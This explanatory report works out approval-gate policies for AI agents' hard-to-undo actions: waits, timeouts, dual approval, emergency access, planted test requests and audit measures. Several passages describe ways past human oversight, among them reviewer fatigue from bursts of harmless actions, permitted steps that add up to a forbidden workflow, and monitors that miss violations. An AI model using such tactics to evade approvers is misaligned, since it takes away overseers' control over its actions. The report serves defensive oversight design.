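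Old incident reports are a poor basis for estimating h, because people discover many problems only by seeing the damage. The Citi employee who noticed the $81 trillion error, for example, was looking at account balances that the payment had already changed. Those balances wouldn't have changed during a wait before posting. The company can't learn much about h from real requests either, since at the assumed rates both approvers would miss a harmful request only about once in 417 working days.

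A better way to estimate h is to plant harmful requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests checking whether reviewers detect incorrect proposals, with the gate blocking the action before it can do damage. The company could show a planted request to everyone it would normally notify and record how long somebody takes to object. It should use problems that its approvers have missed, because people would notice obvious ones sooner, making h look too high.

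The best wait also depends on the cost of delay and the chance of harm. With h = 0.5, it's 9.6 hours if each hour of delay costs $1, as it might for an old database that nobody is in a hurry to delete, and zero if each hour costs $120 or more. A company could also follow the UK banks and delay only suspicious requests. If an automated check picked out requests with a 5% chance of harm, ten times the usual rate, the best wait for those would be 6.8 hours at the original $40 an hour.

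The formula assumes that people cancel the action whenever a problem surfaces, and it leaves out any improvement in the second approver's judgement. It also assumes that h stays constant, but h may drop to almost zero at night, and the finance team that uses the database once a quarter may notice nothing in 2.2 hours unless the gate contacts it.

### How waits fail

A wait does the most damage when the action is a repair. If an outage costs $10,000 an hour, a 2.2-hour wait costs $22,000 and avoids an expected loss of at most $240. The formula gives a wait of zero in that case, so a policy needs a separate route for urgent actions. Waits can also encourage people to submit requests long before they need the action, so that the waiting period starts earlier. Approvers then have to judge plans that may still change.

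The facts behind the first approval can change during the wait. If relevant changes to the database happen once every 100 hours on average, as assumed earlier, there is a 2.2% chance of one during a 2.2-hour wait. *Right to History* (2026), a design for software that controls and records what agents do, sends an approved action through all its checks again. For a request with a waiting period, the gate should run these checks both when the wait ends and just before the action. The second approver can then see what has changed since the first approval, including any objections and any new use of the database.

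The least visible failure is a wait that nobody uses. The gate sends no notice, or sends it to a mailbox that nobody reads, and the second approver clicks Approve as soon as the countdown ends. The log shows two names and a proper interval between them, but h is close to zero and the delay achieved nothing. The same happens if the wait runs outside working hours. A two-hour wait that starts at 17:00 on a Friday ends at 19:00, before most of the people who might object have seen the notice. The waiting period should therefore count only hours when those people are at work.

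### Making the wait and the timeout fit together

A timeout that starts when the request opens keeps running during the wait. If the timeout is shorter than the wait, no second approval can count, and the gate rejects every request. This can easily happen when different people manage the two settings. For example, someone might shorten the timeout from four hours to two without knowing that the waiting period is 2.2 hours. The log then fills with expired requests, and it looks as if the approvers have stopped answering.

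Su and colleagues had a similar problem in their experiment. Their software stopped its timer at 20 minutes by mistake, so 14 people who should have received access later than that never did.

A timeout somewhat longer than the wait can still be too short. The next table applies a 2.2-hour wait to the database deletion, which needs approval from one of three engineers and one of two data owners. It uses the same assumed reply times as before, and the assumption that people start to consider the second approval when the wait ends.

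| Timeout, counted from the opening of the request | Requests that expire |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | All |
| 3 hours | 27% |
| 4 hours | 3.2% |
| 5 hours | 0.4% |

The wait raises the share of requests that the four-hour timeout closes from about one in 3,000 to about one in 32, or one every eight working days.

The fix is to start a new timeout when the wait ends. In the drawing, the first approver has 2 hours to answer, the wait lasts 2.2 hours, and the second approver then has 2.5 hours.

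```
09:00      09:30                    11:42                  14:12
|----------|========================|----------------------|
request    first approval;          wait ends;             request
opens      wait starts              new timeout starts     expires
```

About 0.4% of requests would expire under the same assumptions. A single five-hour timeout works equally well until somebody lengthens the wait to five hours. With separate timeouts, people can change the wait without reducing the second approver's time.

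A request could now stay open for up to 6.7 working hours. The first approval would be at most 4.7 hours old when the second arrived, just within the five hours that facts about this database stay reliable. If the wait runs into the next morning, the first approval will be more than five hours old. The gate should then show the first approver the current facts and ask for confirmation before accepting a second approval.

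## A complete policy, its emergency path and its tests

A written policy settles these choices before the agent makes its first request. Without one, each engineer tends to make them individually. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the freedom developers gave their agents varied much more between people than between kinds of work.

The table gives a policy for the invented company. Its numbers are either assumptions or derived from earlier numbers, and its hours include only time when approvers are on duty.

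| Action | Approvers | What the agent does | Timeout | Waiting period | If nobody answers | Who may approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, within the cumulative limits (380 a day) | None | Carries on | None | None | Runs, with a log entry | Not applicable |
| Needs one approver, such as a production change that engineers can roll back (16 a day) | One | Stops for 5 minutes, then does other work | 5 minutes for the engineer on duty, then 2 hours for the pool | None | Rejected | Any engineer in the pool |
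| Permanent deletion of data, with a worst case above $50,000 | Two | Does other work | 2 hours for the first answer; 2.5 hours for the second, after the wait | 2 hours | Rejected | One engineer and one person from the team that owns the data |
| Other hard-to-undo actions with a worst case above $50,000 | Two | Does other work | 4 hours | None | Rejected | One engineer and one person from the team that owns the system |
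| On the emergency list, during an open incident | One, or two if hard to undo | Stops | 5 minutes, then the next person on call | None | The gate applies a safe fallback chosen in advance | Engineers on call |
| Changes to the agent's permissions, the approval rules or the log, and anything not listed | Prohibited | Carries on without it | None | None | Not applicable | Nobody |

The person who started the agent can't approve its requests, and one rejection closes a request. Each approval allows one exact action to be taken once, and expires half an hour after the last approver answers. Two people must agree to any change to the table or the list of approvers.

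Only deletions have a waiting period, because a company rarely knows how quickly hidden problems surface and deletions can usually be delayed without much harm. If waiting costs $1 an hour, a two-hour wait costs $2 and saves about $43 in expected losses, even when hidden problems take ten hours on average to surface.

### One approver or two over a year

Suppose the company instead let one person approve the hard-to-undo requests while the agent waited. Four requests a day come to about 1,000 a year, of which 5 are harmful. The next table assumes that each approver misses 20% of harmful requests and that r, the correlation between two approvers' misses, is 0.5. Each review costs $20, each hour of delay costs $40, and hidden problems surface after two hours on average. Dollar figures in the table are rounded to the nearest $5,000.

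| Per year | One approver, agent stops | Two approvers, agent carries on | Two approvers and a two-hour wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions that run | 1 | 0.6 | 0.22 |
| Expected loss | $400,000 | $240,000 | $90,000 |
| Approvers' time, at 3 minutes a decision | 50 hours | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| Cost of reviews | $20,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Average delay per request | 12 minutes | 38 minutes | 2 hours 38 minutes |
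| Cost of delay | $10,000 | $25,000 | $105,000 |
| Agent's idle time | 200 hours | None, if it has other work | None, if it has other work |
| Total cost | $430,000 | $305,000 | $235,000 |

The first column assumes the gate sends each request to all five people and takes the first answer. If it sent each request to one named person, the agent would be idle for 1,000 hours. In the other columns, an engineer and a data owner must both approve.

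The second approver saves the company about $125,000 a year. That figure doesn't include idle time, because the agent could also do other work while waiting for a single approver. But if the agent stopped working while it waited for two approvers, it would be idle for about 630 hours.

The second approver costs about $37 per request ($20 for the review and $17 for the extra delay) and prevents $160 of expected loss. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

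| Assumption | Value used | One approver becomes the cheaper choice if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the approvers' misses | 0.5 | Above 0.88 |
| Loss from a harmful action | $400,000 | Below $93,000 |
| Share of requests that are harmful | 0.5% | Below 0.12% |
| Cost of an hour's delay | $40 | Above $323 |
| Each approver's miss rate, alone or in a pair | 20% | Below 4% or above 96% |
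| Each approver's miss rate in a pair, if it stays at 20% alone | 20% | Above 28% |

Smaller errors in these estimates can add up. If the loss were $200,000 and r were 0.75, the second approver would prevent only $40 of expected loss per request, barely more than the cost. The case for the two-hour wait is even more sensitive to errors. At $40 an hour, the wait is worth its cost only if hidden problems surface within about five hours on average.

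The calculation behind the $50,000 limit for requiring two approvers left out the cost of delay. Including that cost raises the limit to $93,000 for requests where an hour matters, but hardly changes it for requests that aren't urgent, such as deleting an old database.

The company can't check these figures by counting incidents, and a year without any is poor evidence that the policy works. If an average of one harmful action ran each year, about 37 years in 100 would still have none. At an average of 0.6, about 55 in 100 would have none.

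### Better requests compared with more approvers

Some experimental evidence supports improving requests before adding approvers. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, so a prompt that shows only this last step hides the problem.

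| What the volunteers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

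If r is 0.5, two people who see only the short description would both approve 43% of unsafe requests. Even if their misses were unrelated, they would both approve 30%. One person who saw the last version approved 24% and took about as long as the two would take together.

Most of the improvement came from adding facts, and the extra gain from rearranging them could be due to chance. The volunteers were also judging invented work, and because half the requests were unsafe, they had more reason to be suspicious than real approvers. That may be why volunteers given the last version refused 14% of harmless requests, compared with the 3% assumed for the invented company. Two such approvers would wrongly stop about one request a day. Dual control would still be worthwhile unless each wrongful refusal cost more than about $1,000.

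For a database deletion, the most useful line in the approval request might be "The agent deleted this database's only backup yesterday." The gate has to take that fact from a record the agent can't edit. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built for this purpose detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so an approver would not have seen about one in nine.

### The emergency path

If an outage costs $10,000 an hour, as assumed earlier, collecting two ordinary approvals costs about $6,300 even without a waiting period. Security engineers call a faster emergency route "breakglass", after fire alarms behind glass. *Design for Least Privilege*, a book chapter by Barrett, Joyner and other Google engineers, advises restricting it to a few people, monitoring it closely and testing it regularly.

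For the invented company, the rules could be:

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who may invoke it? | The engineer on call, who must link it to an open incident. The agent may only suggest it. |
| Which actions does it allow? | Rolling back a release, restarting a server, suspending an account, blocking network traffic or switching to the backup data centre |
| What does it never allow? | Deleting data or backups, or changing the approval rules or the log |
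| Who gets a notice? | The other approvers and the security team, by text message as soon as it starts |
| When does it end? | When the incident closes, or after one hour |
| Who reviews it? | Someone who wasn't involved, within one working day |

An emergency path can still require another person's approval. *How Google protects its production services* (2024) reports that Google requires it even for emergency access to its most critical services. For sufficiently sensitive services, the request must also cite an ongoing production emergency. Temporary access typically lasts less than a day.

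Waiting five more minutes for a second engineer would cost the invented company about $830. At the miss rates used above, the wait is worth that cost only if more than 2.6% of emergency requests are harmful, about five times the ordinary rate. The share could be that high, since an attacker has good reason to fake an emergency. The policy therefore requires a second engineer only when an emergency action is hard to undo.

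Microsoft warns that a company can lock itself out if every administrator role needs approval before use and nobody with an active role is left to approve. Requiring two people to approve any change to the list of approvers creates the same risk if most of the approvers leave.

Microsoft recommends having at least two emergency accounts that use a different login method from the normal one, and keeping their credentials in separate fireproof safes. AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* similarly warns against an emergency route that relies on the same login system as the normal one. Google lets one person act alone only in a lockout, using keys kept offline, and records the whole session. These accounts are for people, so the agent should have no way to use them, and it should make no changes while the approval gate is down.

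Microsoft advises finding out after each use whether it was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and then checking what the person did. Google teams usually review their own uses, sometimes at a weekly meeting, because colleagues know enough to notice an unusual one. A central group looks for intruders, whose actions may look harmless to any single team. Barrett and colleagues also point out that a log entry for an open-ended session doesn't show what the person did, which is another reason to allow only a short list of actions.

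Frequent use of the emergency path often means that the normal path is too slow. Suppose engineers use the emergency path 12 times in a month, 9 of them to restart the same payment service at night. Restricting it would only make the outages longer. The restart may be harmless enough to run without approval, or the company may need an approver on duty at night.

One common mistake AWS lists is using emergency access because it's easier than the normal process. AWS recommends a separate procedure for each kind of emergency, so that nobody has a general shortcut. To tell misuse from a slow approval process, a reviewer can check whether an incident was open and whether the engineer had first sent a normal request that expired.

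### Planting harmful requests

Planted requests can also measure how many harmful requests the approvers miss. Airports have long tested baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, covers 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners. Screeners' scores predicted how well they detected real prohibited items that people tried to carry through the checkpoint.

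The scores needed about 100 planted images per person before 70% of the variation in them reflected real differences between screeners, and then only if the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than 10% on average. For a score that affects someone's job, that share should ideally be at least 90%, which would take about 390 images per person by the standard formula.

If the invented company plants one request a week, it gets about 50 tests a year, ten times the expected number of real harmful requests. Two of the five people answer each test, so each person answers about 20 a year and would need five years to reach 100. The company therefore shouldn't rank people by these scores, but it can estimate how well the whole process works. If both approvers missed the planted request in 6 of the 50 tests, the true rate of joint misses would probably lie between 6% and 24%. To measure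 this rate, the gate has to collect both answers even when the first is a rejection.

Planting may also make approvers more alert, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. Airport systems immediately show the screener whether the threat was planted, and an approval gate can do the same. Approvers should know that the company runs such tests, but not when.

Some planted requests should be harmful only in combination with earlier steps, as in the invoice file example. The people who design the approval screen shouldn't see all the planted requests in advance. When Apollo Research, a safety company, tested Anthropic's automated check, it kept one set of attacks secret so that Anthropic couldn't adjust the check to them.

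The company should also plant a harmful request after a burst of harmless ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated an attacker who tires out a reviewer this way. When the gate sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. Turan assumed how quickly the reviewer tires, so the result is a reason to run the test but doesn't support any particular limit on requests.

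Such tests still seem to be rare at leading AI companies, where they would matter most. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring how reliably people at these companies catch problems in agents' activity after automated monitors have screened it. According to the paper, less than 0.01% of that activity reaches dedicated human safety reviewers, and nobody has published a comparable test of their performance.

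### Testing whether approvers answer

Planted requests may not reveal that an approver has left the company and can't answer real ones. AWS recommends running the test approvals in its Multi-party approval service every 90 days. AWS's *Baseline an approval team* describes how an administrator picks some or all of the approvers and sends them a test, which they answer in the usual portal. The administrator can then see when each person was last active. AWS attributes unresponsive teams to members leaving, being appointed by mistake or losing interest, and to a badly chosen number of required approvals.

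These tests show whether people answer, not whether they read the request. Someone who approves everything within two seconds would pass.

To test the rest of the process, both data owners can ignore a harmless request during a drill. The drill should confirm that the gate sends them reminders, calls in the substitutes and finally rejects the request, and that the agent accepts the rejection. The emergency path also needs drills. Microsoft recommends running them at least every 90 days and after staff changes, and checking that the alerts go off.

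The company should also test whether somebody can vote in a colleague's name. An administrator could reset a colleague's login and try to approve a test request with it. The emailed code that AWS requires for each vote should stop this, unless the administrator can also read the colleague's email.

A code doesn't help much if an attacker controls the approvers' computers. Barrett and colleagues note that when all approvers use the same kind of company-managed computer, an attacker who can take over one may be able to take over several. For very risky operations, they suggest that the person making the request also confirm it on a specially secured phone.

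### What to measure

Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions. Singapore's framework for agentic AI suggests auditing how effective human approvals are, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*. The next table lists six measures for the hard-to-undo requests, with the values that the example's assumptions imply.

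| Measure | Expected value | What an unusual value may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests that an approver approves | About 97% | A sudden fall may mean that the agent is proposing worse actions |
| Seconds per decision | 180 | Many answers within 15 seconds suggest that people aren't reading |
| Share of requests that expire | 0.4% with the wait, 0.03% without | A rise suggests absent approvers or a timeout that is too short |
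| Share of requests on which the two approvers disagree | About 6% | Almost none suggests copying, inattention or fear of refusing |
| Emergency uses per month | Depends on the number of incidents | Repeated use for one task suggests that the normal path is too slow |
| Share of planted requests that at least one approver rejects | 88% | A fall means that more harmful requests would get through |

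A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether an approver catches harmful requests. If 5 of 1,000 requests are harmful and approvers wrongly reject 3% of the harmless ones, an approver who catches every harmful request approves about 965, and one who catches none approves about 970. Chance variation is as large as that gap.

Time per decision is more useful, but a long time doesn't always mean a careful review. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who read a log in time order took longer and approved more unsafe requests than those who saw the combined effect. Leaving a browser tab open during lunch also makes a review look long.

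AWS customers get some of the counts without building anything. AWS's *Team health for Multi-party approval* describes a monthly email that lists how many requests and responses the service received and how many requests expired or were cancelled. The email also names teams with inactive approvers.

Some disagreement between approvers is healthy. Turan had a language model judge the risk of 125 difficult actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The cautious reviewer called 45 of the actions safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Real approvers may differ less. If two of them keep disagreeing about the same type of action, the policy probably doesn't define the risk clearly enough.

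If approvers never disagree, the cause may be social pressure, such as an engineer not daring to refuse a manager's request. Barrett and colleagues consider multi-party approval of little value unless people can say no. They suggest letting approvers refer a decision to a security team afterwards, and having someone independent audit a share of the approvals. That audit should include requests from senior staff, which approvers may find hardest to refuse.
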